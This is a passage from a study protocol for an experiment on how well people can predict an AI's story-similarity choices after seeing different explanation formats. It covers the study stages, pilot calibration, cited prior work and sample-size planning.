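1. **Learning.** Participants see 20 triples. For each one, they pick a story, read the verdict and any explanation, and pick again. Ten of the triples have an answer that nearly all human judges accept, and the AI is wrong on four of those. This allows a separate count of how often people accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones.
2. **Prediction.** Participants see 20 new triples without verdicts or explanations and predict which story the AI will choose. This is the main measure.
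3. **Checking.** They look for a false statement about a story in a new explanation, and describe in their own words how the AI chooses.
4. **Preference.** They see all the formats side by side and say which they would want to use.

The preference question comes last because seeing several formats together can change people's reactions. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), the type of explanation affected trust when people could compare several responses, but made little difference when they saw only one.

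The prediction stage needs a pilot to check that it is neither too hard nor too easy. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people predicted a model's outputs only slightly better than by guessing, with or without explanations, so the test could not have separated good formats from bad ones. A test can be too easy if people can do the AI's task themselves, because they can then predict its outputs without using the explanations. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) raises this possibility for a test in which people predicted how a model would classify reviews. Readers of short stories could likewise predict many of the AI's choices by picking the story they themselves find closer. The AI's choice should therefore differ from most people's on about half of the new triples.

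The most important comparisons are between the tree and each of three alternatives: the transcript, the prose and the single rationale. Correcting for three tests raises the number of people needed per group from about 90 to about 120, or 600 in total. If the tree group predicts better than the transcript and prose groups, the layout helps. If those three groups do equally well but better than the rationale group, the benefit comes from the debaters' arguments rather than the layout. If no group predicts better than the people who saw only verdicts, the explanations have taught readers nothing about how the AI chooses, even if readers enjoyed them.
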